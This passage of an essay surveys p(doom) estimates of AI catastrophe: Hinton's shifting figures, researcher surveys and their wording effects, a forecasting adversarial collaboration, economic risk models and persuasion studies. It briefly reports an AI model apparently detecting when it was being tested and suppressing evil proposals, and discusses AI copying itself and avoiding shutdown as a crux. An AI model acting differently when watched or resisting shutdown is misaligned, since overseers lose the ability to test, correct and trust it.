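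AI models are probably an extreme case of deference. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answer is unlikely to be an independent judgement. If so, someone who asks a chatbot to check Hinton's estimate may get an average that already includes it. Kauk also warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

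### Ten to twenty per cent of what?

Hinton has also given the same range for different events. In December 2024, it was the chance of human extinction within three decades, according to *The Guardian*'s *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). In April 2025, it was the chance that AIs will "take over", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In a June 2025 transcript from The Singju Post, it was the chance that "they'll wipe us out", with no deadline. A month later, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

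These statements are consistent with each other because the range is so wide. Someone who gives 18% for a takeover and 12% for extinction can describe both as 10% to 20%. But the statements suggest that the number reflects a general level of alarm more than a view about any one of these events.

Hinton would probably agree, since he called the figure a "wild guess" in the April interview and "just gut" in the June one. In August 2026 he repeated the range on CNN and said, according to Axios, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

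Hinton's timeline has changed more than his percentage. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of his BBC interview that September, reports that he first expected the danger in thirty to fifty years, then in ten to twenty, and now perhaps in ten or less. In the same interview he called 10% "not unreasonable", which looks slightly less worried than 15%, the middle of his 2024 range. But the 2024 range covered thirty years, and 10% spread evenly over a decade is about twice the yearly risk.

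In October Hinton went further, saying that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He was replying to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

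That reasonably explains why Hinton gives a number, but the number can't be only a signal of seriousness. Every car has some chance of rolling over, and people get in anyway because the chance is tiny. The comparison works only if the risk from AI is near 10%. Hinton evidently believes it is, since he also told the BBC it would be silly to say 1%.

### What the lists leave out

Wikipedia's list gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He never gave that range as an estimate, although it looks like one from someone who is extremely unsure. In a 2022 post, he imagined that very powerful AI would arrive soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and discussed whether it would take over. He wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy" for anyone who put the odds of a takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%.

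He was saying which views he considered overconfident. His own number could have been 20% or 80%, and it would have applied only to takeover in that scenario. Anyone who treats the midpoint of the range, 50%, as his estimate groups him with Christiano and Irving based on a number he didn't give.

Rounding also loses information. Two entries are listed as "greater than 0%", which is less informative than the answers it replaced. According to the footnotes, Sam Altman answered "Big enough to take seriously" and Demis Hassabis answered "Worth researching really carefully".

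The dates in the table can also be misleading. Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, has an entry of about 5–50% dated May 2025. That is when an editor looked up the source, a LessWrong interview from May 2011. A reader would naturally assume that Legg gave the estimate after ChatGPT was released.

Wikipedia's editors quote Karnofsky's sentence in a footnote, note Irving's condition and give both of Hinton's figures. But people who repeat the numbers in conversation or rank them seldom include these details.

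### When researchers answer the same question

Surveys can avoid most of these problems by asking everyone the same question, but the largest one had four different questions about the worst outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes this survey, which was conducted in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. Three of the questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one of those three. The fourth asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to assign probabilities, adding up to 100%, to long-run effects ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

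| What the respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, e.g. human extinction | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

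The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist can therefore correctly report either that the typical AI researcher says 5% or that AI researchers say 16% on average.

The second row is strange because the second question covers only part of what the first one covers. If people lose control of advanced AI and die out, an AI advance has caused their extinction. The second question should therefore have received lower answers, but its median was twice as high. The gap between the means is more than twice what chance would typically produce between groups of this size, and there was a gap in the same direction in the 2022 survey. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made that outcome easier to imagine, and Verdon accuses doomers of having the same effect on themselves.

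The mean in the fourth row is far lower, which is just as odd. Respondents were told to assume that very capable machines will exist, which should raise the estimate, and "extremely bad" is if anything broader than extinction or disempowerment. The most likely reason for the lower mean is that respondents had to give some of their 100% to the good outcomes, and so were thinking about those outcomes as they answered.

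Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference to the answers. The median stayed the same, and the fall in the mean is small enough to be chance. Perhaps most researchers think that anything AI does to us will happen within a century, or perhaps they didn't pay much attention to the deadline.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that effects like these are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the average answer. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, which seems right. But a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may reflect only their wording.

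Newer figures for the same group have been slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025) asked for some in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon. In November 2026, Kauk was still comparing the models with the 2023 answers.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a modified version of the question at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people they analysed was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. Most of these people had presumably come because the subject already worried them, but the question was also different. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference, and admit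 that this may have raised the answers. They also offered seven ranges, with 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", in the middle, and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale. The tenfold gap therefore can't show how much more worried the audience was than the researchers.

### Does 5% mean "I can't rule it out"?

Three of the four medians in the 2023 survey were 5%, and the number is common elsewhere. Destiny ended at 5%, and the technology journalist Casey Newton gives the same figure. On Wikipedia's list, seven of the roughly forty entries are 5% or a range starting at 5%, and nobody on it gives a single figure between 0% and 5%.

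A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks people use 5% as a stand-in for "can't rule it out". The commenter argues that the factors that determine the risk are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so reasonable estimates should be equally spread out, with some people at 5%, others at 0.1% and others at one in a million, but hardly anyone says 0.1%.

The best evidence on this question comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds after seeing the odds of some rare events. People who held a definite belief about the risk wouldn't differ by a factor of 750,000 because of the format. Many people seem to choose 5% because they want to give a small number, and 5% feels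 small as a percentage.

The researchers' answers fit this too. Their median was the same whether or not the question had a deadline, and a person who says 5% to mean "I can't rule it out" will give that answer in both cases.

That explanation doesn't account for every 5%. The commenter was replying to someone who said they had found the arguments of very worried experts persuasive, reached a fairly high number, and then lowered it because those experts mostly talk to one another. Superforecasters, who have practice with small probabilities, gave a median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, so people can give figures below 1% when they believe them. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and suggest that people with quantitative training may be harder to sway with examples.

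Many people who say "5%" on the spot probably mean only that doom is unlikely but possible. Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk should refuse to build superintelligence if the risk is 5% and go ahead if it is 0.1%. A safety advocate who hears "5%" from an accelerationist may think the argument is over, when the accelerationist was only being polite about a remote possibility. It would help to ask whether 1 in 1,000 sounds too low, because someone who means 5% should say it is fifty times too low.

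## What do people with different numbers disagree about?

Even when two people answer the same carefully worded question, one may say 20% and the other 0.1%. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute spent two months trying to find out why through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would bring their views closer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

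### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people. In its earlier tournament, the eleven sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the group it called "concerned", the institute looked for people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found eleven safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

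The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

"Existential catastrophe" meant only either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over billions of people wouldn't have counted.

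| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
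| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups were almost certain that AI would become powerful by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group expected people to lose control of the future within a generation, and the sceptics thought it would take more than four centuries. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

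The two groups nearly agree in the fifth row, but that question, unlike the first, covers a thousand years and also counts a halving of the population or a collapse in people's reported well-being. The longer period probably matters more. When the institute kept the 2100 deadline and asked only about the deaths of most people, the groups were still at 1% and 32%. Much of the disagreement between 0.12% and 20% is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous.

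The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. Someone who knew only these sceptics' p(doom) would probably have misjudged their views on policy.

### The best crux closed 5% of the gap

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The best one was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

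Rosenberg and colleagues work through the case of two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% while Blake would hardly move, so they would be further apart than before. If METR found nothing, Yael would come down to 19.4%. Their combined forecast gave a positive finding a chance of about 22%, so they could expect their future disagreement to be

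0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

compared with 22.7 at the start. (Rosenberg and colleagues put it slightly lower, at 21.5, which is where their figure of about 5% comes from.)

Blake was unusually hard to persuade. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The questions that mattered most to one group often mattered little to the other. If a panel chosen by the concerned group agreed by 2030 that somebody had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue the goals people want it to), the median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic wouldn't have changed theirs. Sceptics responded to events, and their median would have risen to 1.5% if an AI influenced a democratic election on its own initiative.

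This stemmed from a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned group might rely on theory because people who predict a break with history can't use history as support. This is plausible, and it would mean that a preference for theory is partly a cause of a high p(doom) and partly an effect of it.

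The study has limits beyond its size. The institute picked people who would be pleasant to argue with, and the forecasts on most of the cruxes took about ten minutes each. More importantly for the public debate, it chose the sceptics for their low numbers, not for wanting faster AI. The study is therefore much better evidence about why forecasters disagree than about why accelerationists and safety advocates do.

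### A tool or an agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more people but in less depth. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds of respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. In the main questions, they rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," rather than giving a p(doom).

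The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who thought humans could always switch AI off also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that others overstated the catastrophic risks, and that developers should build advanced AI soon. Other respondents saw AI as an agent that would come to want self-preservation and control, and were more worried. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement that AI can always be switched off, and the academics averaged 2.9.

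If Field is right, two people may give different numbers because they are imagining different kinds of AI. Asking them whether the AI will have goals of its own would then reveal the disagreement faster than asking for a percentage.

People can also be worried while thinking that others exaggerate. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

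Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with almost any goal would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought humans could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

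Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Respondents who read a short passage about AI risk during the survey barely changed their answers, and the institute's sceptics stayed near 0.1% after a median of 80 hours of work.

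Nine out of ten people who were sent the survey didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work.

### Builders with high numbers

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are building AI even though Amodei's number is 25% and Musk's is up to 20%. The sceptics in the institute's study gave far lower numbers, yet some of them wanted a strong policy response to a 1% risk. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that developers such as Sam Altman acknowledge that AI could be both more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

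People who build AI can believe their own p(doom) numbers and still build it, because a company usually isn't choosing between a world with advanced AI and a world without it. Anthropic's public defence is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 27% if Anthropic closes and 25% if it carries on. Amodei should then carry on, even though 25% is appalling. Now suppose someone else also says 25% but thinks that one more strong competitor makes everybody hurry, so the risk would be 22% without Anthropic. That person should want Anthropic to close. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore consistently want opposite things.

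This defence depends on comparing the two percentages, but hardly anyone asks for both. The belief is also very convenient for anyone who owns shares in the company. When someone building AI says 25%, an interviewer should ask what the number would be if their company stopped.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

People who agree about the danger can also disagree about how much risk to accept. The simple threshold for accepting it compares the value of success with the harm of catastrophe, but doesn't explain how to determine either. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that an economics journal published the following year, derives both from how much people value getting richer.

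Suppose that every year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing them all. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Society decides how many years to use the AI before switching it off, and the survivors keep their new wealth for ever. Another year is worth the risk as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

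where the value of a year of life is measured in years of ordinary spending. For the United States today, Jones puts it at about 6, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The left side is then 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%, so it makes sense to start. As people become richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of spending.

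How soon they reach that point depends on how much they enjoy extra money when they already have plenty, which economists call the curvature of utility. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of 1 in 3 that everyone dies. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%. If each adds a quarter as much as the one before, the acceptable risk is 2%.

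A small change in the facts can matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side is 12%, and nobody in the model should switch the AI on at all.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which all the risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| How much well-being each doubling of consumption adds | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves |
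|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second row shows that even infinite wealth can add little to well-being. On Jones's assumptions, an average American life today provides 6 units of well-being a year, and no amount of money could raise that above 7. Living longer adds more, because people don't tire of extra years as they do of extra possessions. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which justifies a risk of more than 25% even for people who care little about getting richer.

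So if two people both say 10% and expect AI to bring only rapid growth, the one in the top row should build it and the one in the second row should refuse. If they learned that AI would also double their lifespans, both should build it.

The model implies that very rich AI builders should refuse the yearly gamble that everyone else accepts, and that poor people should be the most willing to take it. Even with logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a thousand times as much as the average American would value a year of life at about thirteen years of spending. Musk probably doesn't build AI for money, which is a reason not to infer anyone's real motives from this model.

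Jones leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people would find the first worse. Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in his model. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, future generations also live longer, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is a reason to be wary of basing policy directly on such models.

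Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing among futures in which AI does all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions. The best future brings enormous abundance, while others end in extinction, either at once or much later. With realistic attitudes to risk, the planner would pay a lot to make extinction less likely, and might give up the technology if some risk remained. Only a planner for whom well-being can grow without limit would accept the risk, and even that planner would pay a lot to reduce it.

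Growiec and Prettner infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety even if p(doom) is low. This conclusion is more useful to a government than an argument about whether the figure is 5% or 20%, but it holds only if the spending reduces the risk. Many accelerationists would also reject their starting assumption that AI will take over irreversibly and that the only question is whether it will be friendly. People who think of AI as a tool don't expect a takeover.

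### Facts or values?

How quickly extra wealth loses value to someone (the curvature of their utility) is a matter of values, and so is the weight they give to future generations. Accelerationists and safety advocates may therefore want different things, or they may only expect different things to happen.

Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, takes the second view. In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), she argues that the stakes put most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive.

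The largest study of the question mostly supports Grace, if "facts" include predictions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI over eight years. It used language models to break each argument into its premises, including some unstated ones. It then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, more than 9,000 pairs, and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. In the version updated in September 2026, 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present or past facts, and only 11% were about values.

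Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the public lists of p(doom) estimates. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AIs could repair the damage done by bad ones.

People seldom state their values, so a transcript may make them look more united than they are. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by filling in missing premises, and about two fifths of the value premises they recorded were unstated. Their method can also detect conflicts over values, which made up about a third of the disagreements in arguments about AI companions. But a podcast guest asked whether AI will kill everyone will naturally address that question, and the result might be different if Fridman asked guests what they would give up to prevent that outcome.

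Matthew Barnett, who puts himself on the accelerationist side, wrote in a reply to Grace's post that his disagreements with others often come down to values. He asked how bad it would be if slowing AI delayed medicines that could have saved our ageing parents. He put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at 4%, so he wasn't relying on the risk being zero.

In the discussion that followed, people said how much a year's delay would have to reduce existential risk to be worth it. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, all things considered, he would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring other dangers in the meantime, such as nuclear war, he would accept it for 0.002 points. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that governments would choose a figure closer to 0.01. Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer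 to a full point. The highest of these figures is 500 times the lowest, which is a real difference in values.

Yet Barnett then wrote that his main disagreement with Greenblatt was probably factual. Greenblatt thought that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third. Barnett doubted that even a long pause would make more than a tiny difference, because he thought researchers learn to make AI safe by developing and using it.

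Their own figures suggest he was right about where the disagreement lay. If a two-year pause halved Barnett's 4%, it would remove two percentage points of risk, or one for each year of delay. That is about the trade-off he attributes to common sense, so if Greenblatt is right about the effects of a pause, the arguments for and against it would be nearly balanced even by Barnett's standards. If a pause removed only a hundredth of a percentage point, Greenblatt's main figure would imply opposing it.

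Other commenters saw the same pattern in the race with China. Some people think the risk is substantial but still want America to develop AI faster, because they expect a worse future if a rival builds superintelligence first. One reply pointed out that this view still depends mostly on a prediction about how bad that future would be.

People may also agree less about values than they seem to, since they can adopt factual beliefs that suit what they want. Field's respondents who wanted AI soon also tended to think it would be easy to switch off. That belief may be why some of them wanted AI soon, but others may have adopted it because they already wanted AI soon.

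### Would it matter if AI replaced us?

Grace's argument doesn't apply to people who, like Lumpenspace, wouldn't mind being succeeded by machines. He replied to the post that a universe with no intelligence in it is less likely with advanced AI than without it.

A critic replied to him that even his disagreement with safety advocates is partly factual, because he assumes that the successors would have something like happiness or a love of beauty. This is a good reply, since a machine that covered the galaxy with paperclips and felt nothing would presumably disappoint him too.

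That argument doesn't work against Barnett, who wrote that he doesn't particularly favour humans over AIs. He thinks beings matter because they have complex preferences and act on long-term plans, even if those preferences look bizarre or meaningless to us. On that view, the paperclip maker's success could be worth something in itself. Greenblatt objected that even someone who holds such a view should think some futures enormously better than others, and so would still have reason to care which AI took over.

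No amount of forecasting would settle this disagreement. Barnett and a safety advocate could both say 4%, see the same future, and still disagree about how much had been lost. The disagreement also shows how much the economists' models depend on a moral choice made at the start. Jones assigns zero value to a world without people, and Growiec and Prettner judge every outcome by human welfare. Most readers would do the same, but an accelerationist who values the successors would accept a much larger risk without making an arithmetic mistake.

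### Tyranny or extinction?

Guillaume Verdon fears concentrated power more than he fears an AI takeover. This view combines a prediction with a value judgement, and a made-up example can separate the two.

| | Chance of extinction | Chance of permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds AI freely | 10% | 2% |
| A world authority controls AI | 3% | 15% |

Two people could accept every number in this table and still choose differently. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is a quarter as bad as extinction would prefer the world authority, because 3 + 15/4 is less than 10 + 2/4. Someone who thinks they are equally bad would prefer freedom, because 10 + 2 is less than 3 + 15. The two options are equal if tyranny is a little more than half as bad as extinction.

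Verdon, who has said he would rather die than live under such a tyranny, presumably considers it at least as bad as extinction. Many safety advocates would consider extinction much worse, because a tyranny might fall one day, although by definition a permanent one wouldn't. They would also dispute the 15%, and some would dispute the 2%, since a race could end with the winner ruling everyone.

A single p(doom) that covers both outcomes adds their chances together, which gives them equal weight. In this example it would be 12% with free development and 18% under the world authority. A safety advocate could therefore prefer the world authority despite its higher p(doom), and an accelerationist could prefer free development even though it is more likely to kill everybody.

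## Does asking for the number change anyone's mind?

Most disagreements about AI catastrophe are about what will happen, so good arguments ought to change some people's estimates. Kestin and Soares had a chance to measure this at the March 2026 Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after. In between, Soares made his case for about 13 minutes, Kestin raised questions and counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

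About 180 people came, of whom 89 answered both surveys. Half worked outside academia and only four were undergraduates. Each respondent chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share who put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
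| Share "very" or "completely" confident in their answer | 17% | 28% |

The median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People answered in 20-point ranges, so a few changed answers can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose by about six points. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer, although someone who moved from 41% to 59% would have stayed in the same range.

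The people who moved most were those who knew least about the subject.

| How much they had already heard about the risk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups had started at about the same level, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence.

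Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Self-selection can explain the high starting figures, but not why the same people's figures had risen an hour later. It also makes the result hard to generalise, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably easier to persuade than those who stay at home. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the real effect was smaller.

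The study also can't separate the effect of giving a number from the effect of hearing an hour of argument, because everyone did both. A better test would be to ask a random half of the audience for a figure beforehand. Those people might change their views less than the others, because committing to a number could make them want to stick to it.

### Four months of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had about four months to persuade one another and were paid to do so. At the end, the median AI specialist still thought extinction from AI by 2100 several times as likely as the median superforecaster did, and neither group had changed the other's views much. One participant later complained that the online set-up wasn't designed for exploring particular disagreements in depth. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project was designed for that, but it barely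 changed the sceptics' views either.

In theory, people should adjust their estimates when they hear someone else's, even without hearing the arguments behind it. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability. If Ana says 20% and Ben says 1%, each learns that the other has evidence for a different figure, and each should adjust. If they keep announcing their new figures, they will end up agreeing, even if they never share that evidence.

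The tournament's participants didn't meet these conditions. They began with different assumptions about how quickly the world changes, and each side could think the other was reasoning badly. People have no reason to move towards a forecaster's number if they think the forecaster has made a mistake.

### Guests who move, and guests who don't

Liron Shapira asks for the number more often than anyone, and he doesn't claim that it converts people. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, he tells the hosts of another podcast that a guest's figure usually doesn't change. His biggest success at that point was a guest whose figure had risen by five percentage points. Destiny raised his to 5% later.

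The guest was almost certainly Liam Robins, whose p(doom) went from 3% to 8% in an episode published in July 2025. Robins was likely to be open to persuasion. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), written before the recording, he admits that he reached his earlier figure "mostly through vibes". He had worked through the stops on the Doom Train only because Shapira's show had given him a list of them.

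Shapira's chapter list for the episode shows where Robins changed his estimates. About ten minutes in, Robins lowered the chance that intelligence yields moral goodness from 30% to between 15% and 20%. The jump to 8% came much later, after more than 15 minutes on his argument that AI developers and government officials would know about a serious danger, and that they seemed calm.

Robins dropped that argument in August 2026, calling it "incredibly politically naive" in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. Shapira's objections may have taken a year to persuade him, but he also had new evidence, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the government to help slow the technology down. He measures his change from the 3.38% he had published before the debate and doesn't mention the 8% he reached on air, which suggests that he didn't take that figure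 very seriously.

His beliefs about AI had hardly changed. His estimate before allowing for other people's opinions had risen from 37.5% to 42.2%. Last year's discount would have reduced the new estimate to 3.8%, while this year's method would have reduced the old one to 15.5%. So his new views about AI explain no more than about two points of the fourteen-point rise, and the rest comes from the change in how he allows for other people's opinions.

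The only opinion he still allows for is that of the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He gives it a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.4%

He says the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given a p(doom) of about 9%, and a weight of 40% about 26%. This is the clearest example of somebody changing a p(doom) because of another person's number, and it made him less worried. The superforecasters' figure lowered his estimate by 25 points, whereas Shapira had raised it by 5.

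Carl Feynman, an AI engineer and the son of the physicist Richard Feynman, gave Shapira a p(doom) of 43% at a conference in 2025. When someone online remarked that forecasters who give precise numbers tend to be more accurate, Feynman explained that he had picked 50% "based on feels", then moved it up or down a few points every few weeks, depending on the news. His estimate had once been in the 70s and was now 41%.

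Feynman's last two changes went in opposite directions. He raised his figure after a test found that Anthropic's model Claude proposed evil actions slightly more often with each version, until the rate suddenly fell to zero. He concluded that Claude had become clever enough to detect when someone was testing it, which he had predicted in about 2002. He lowered his figure when prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence.

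Feynman rightly thinks the adjustments are easier to defend than the 50% he started with. But the answer still depends mostly on the starting point. Going from 50% to 41% multiplies the odds of doom by about 0.7. Someone who started at 10% and reacted to the same news in the same way would now be at about 7%. The two could agree about every headline for years and still have very different estimates.

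People may also count only the predictions that came true. Feynman told Shapira that he hadn't expected AI models to be as moral as they seemed, and that alignment looked much more possible than he had imagined. Those surprises should lower his figure for the same reason that a successful prediction raises it.

### What persuaded Timothy Gowers

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, spent three hours discussing the danger from AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025. The conversation was meant for publication but never appeared. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) thinks this was probably because he hadn't taken the risk seriously enough and had offered only the objections everyone thinks of first. His main objection was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

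Gowers began to take the danger more seriously when he read about it. Another mathematician gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner, and he finished it within 24 hours. He found it better than he had expected and useful for organising his thoughts. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and only hopes that people who dismiss the risk will learn the standard replies to their objections.

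A book has advantages over a debate. A reader can stop to think about a reply or go back to one that seemed weak, and doesn't have to concede anything in front of an opponent. But Gowers had other reasons to reconsider. Jacob Tsimerman had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety immediately after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, and had asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed, and decided he ought to think harder about the subject. There had also been alarming incidents involving AI, so the same book might not have moved him in 2025.

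He had put off reading it partly because he was afraid of the number he might arrive at. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He compares this to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Asking someone like this for a p(doom) may make them avoid the subject, because a high answer would oblige them to act.

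### Should safety advocates stop asking?

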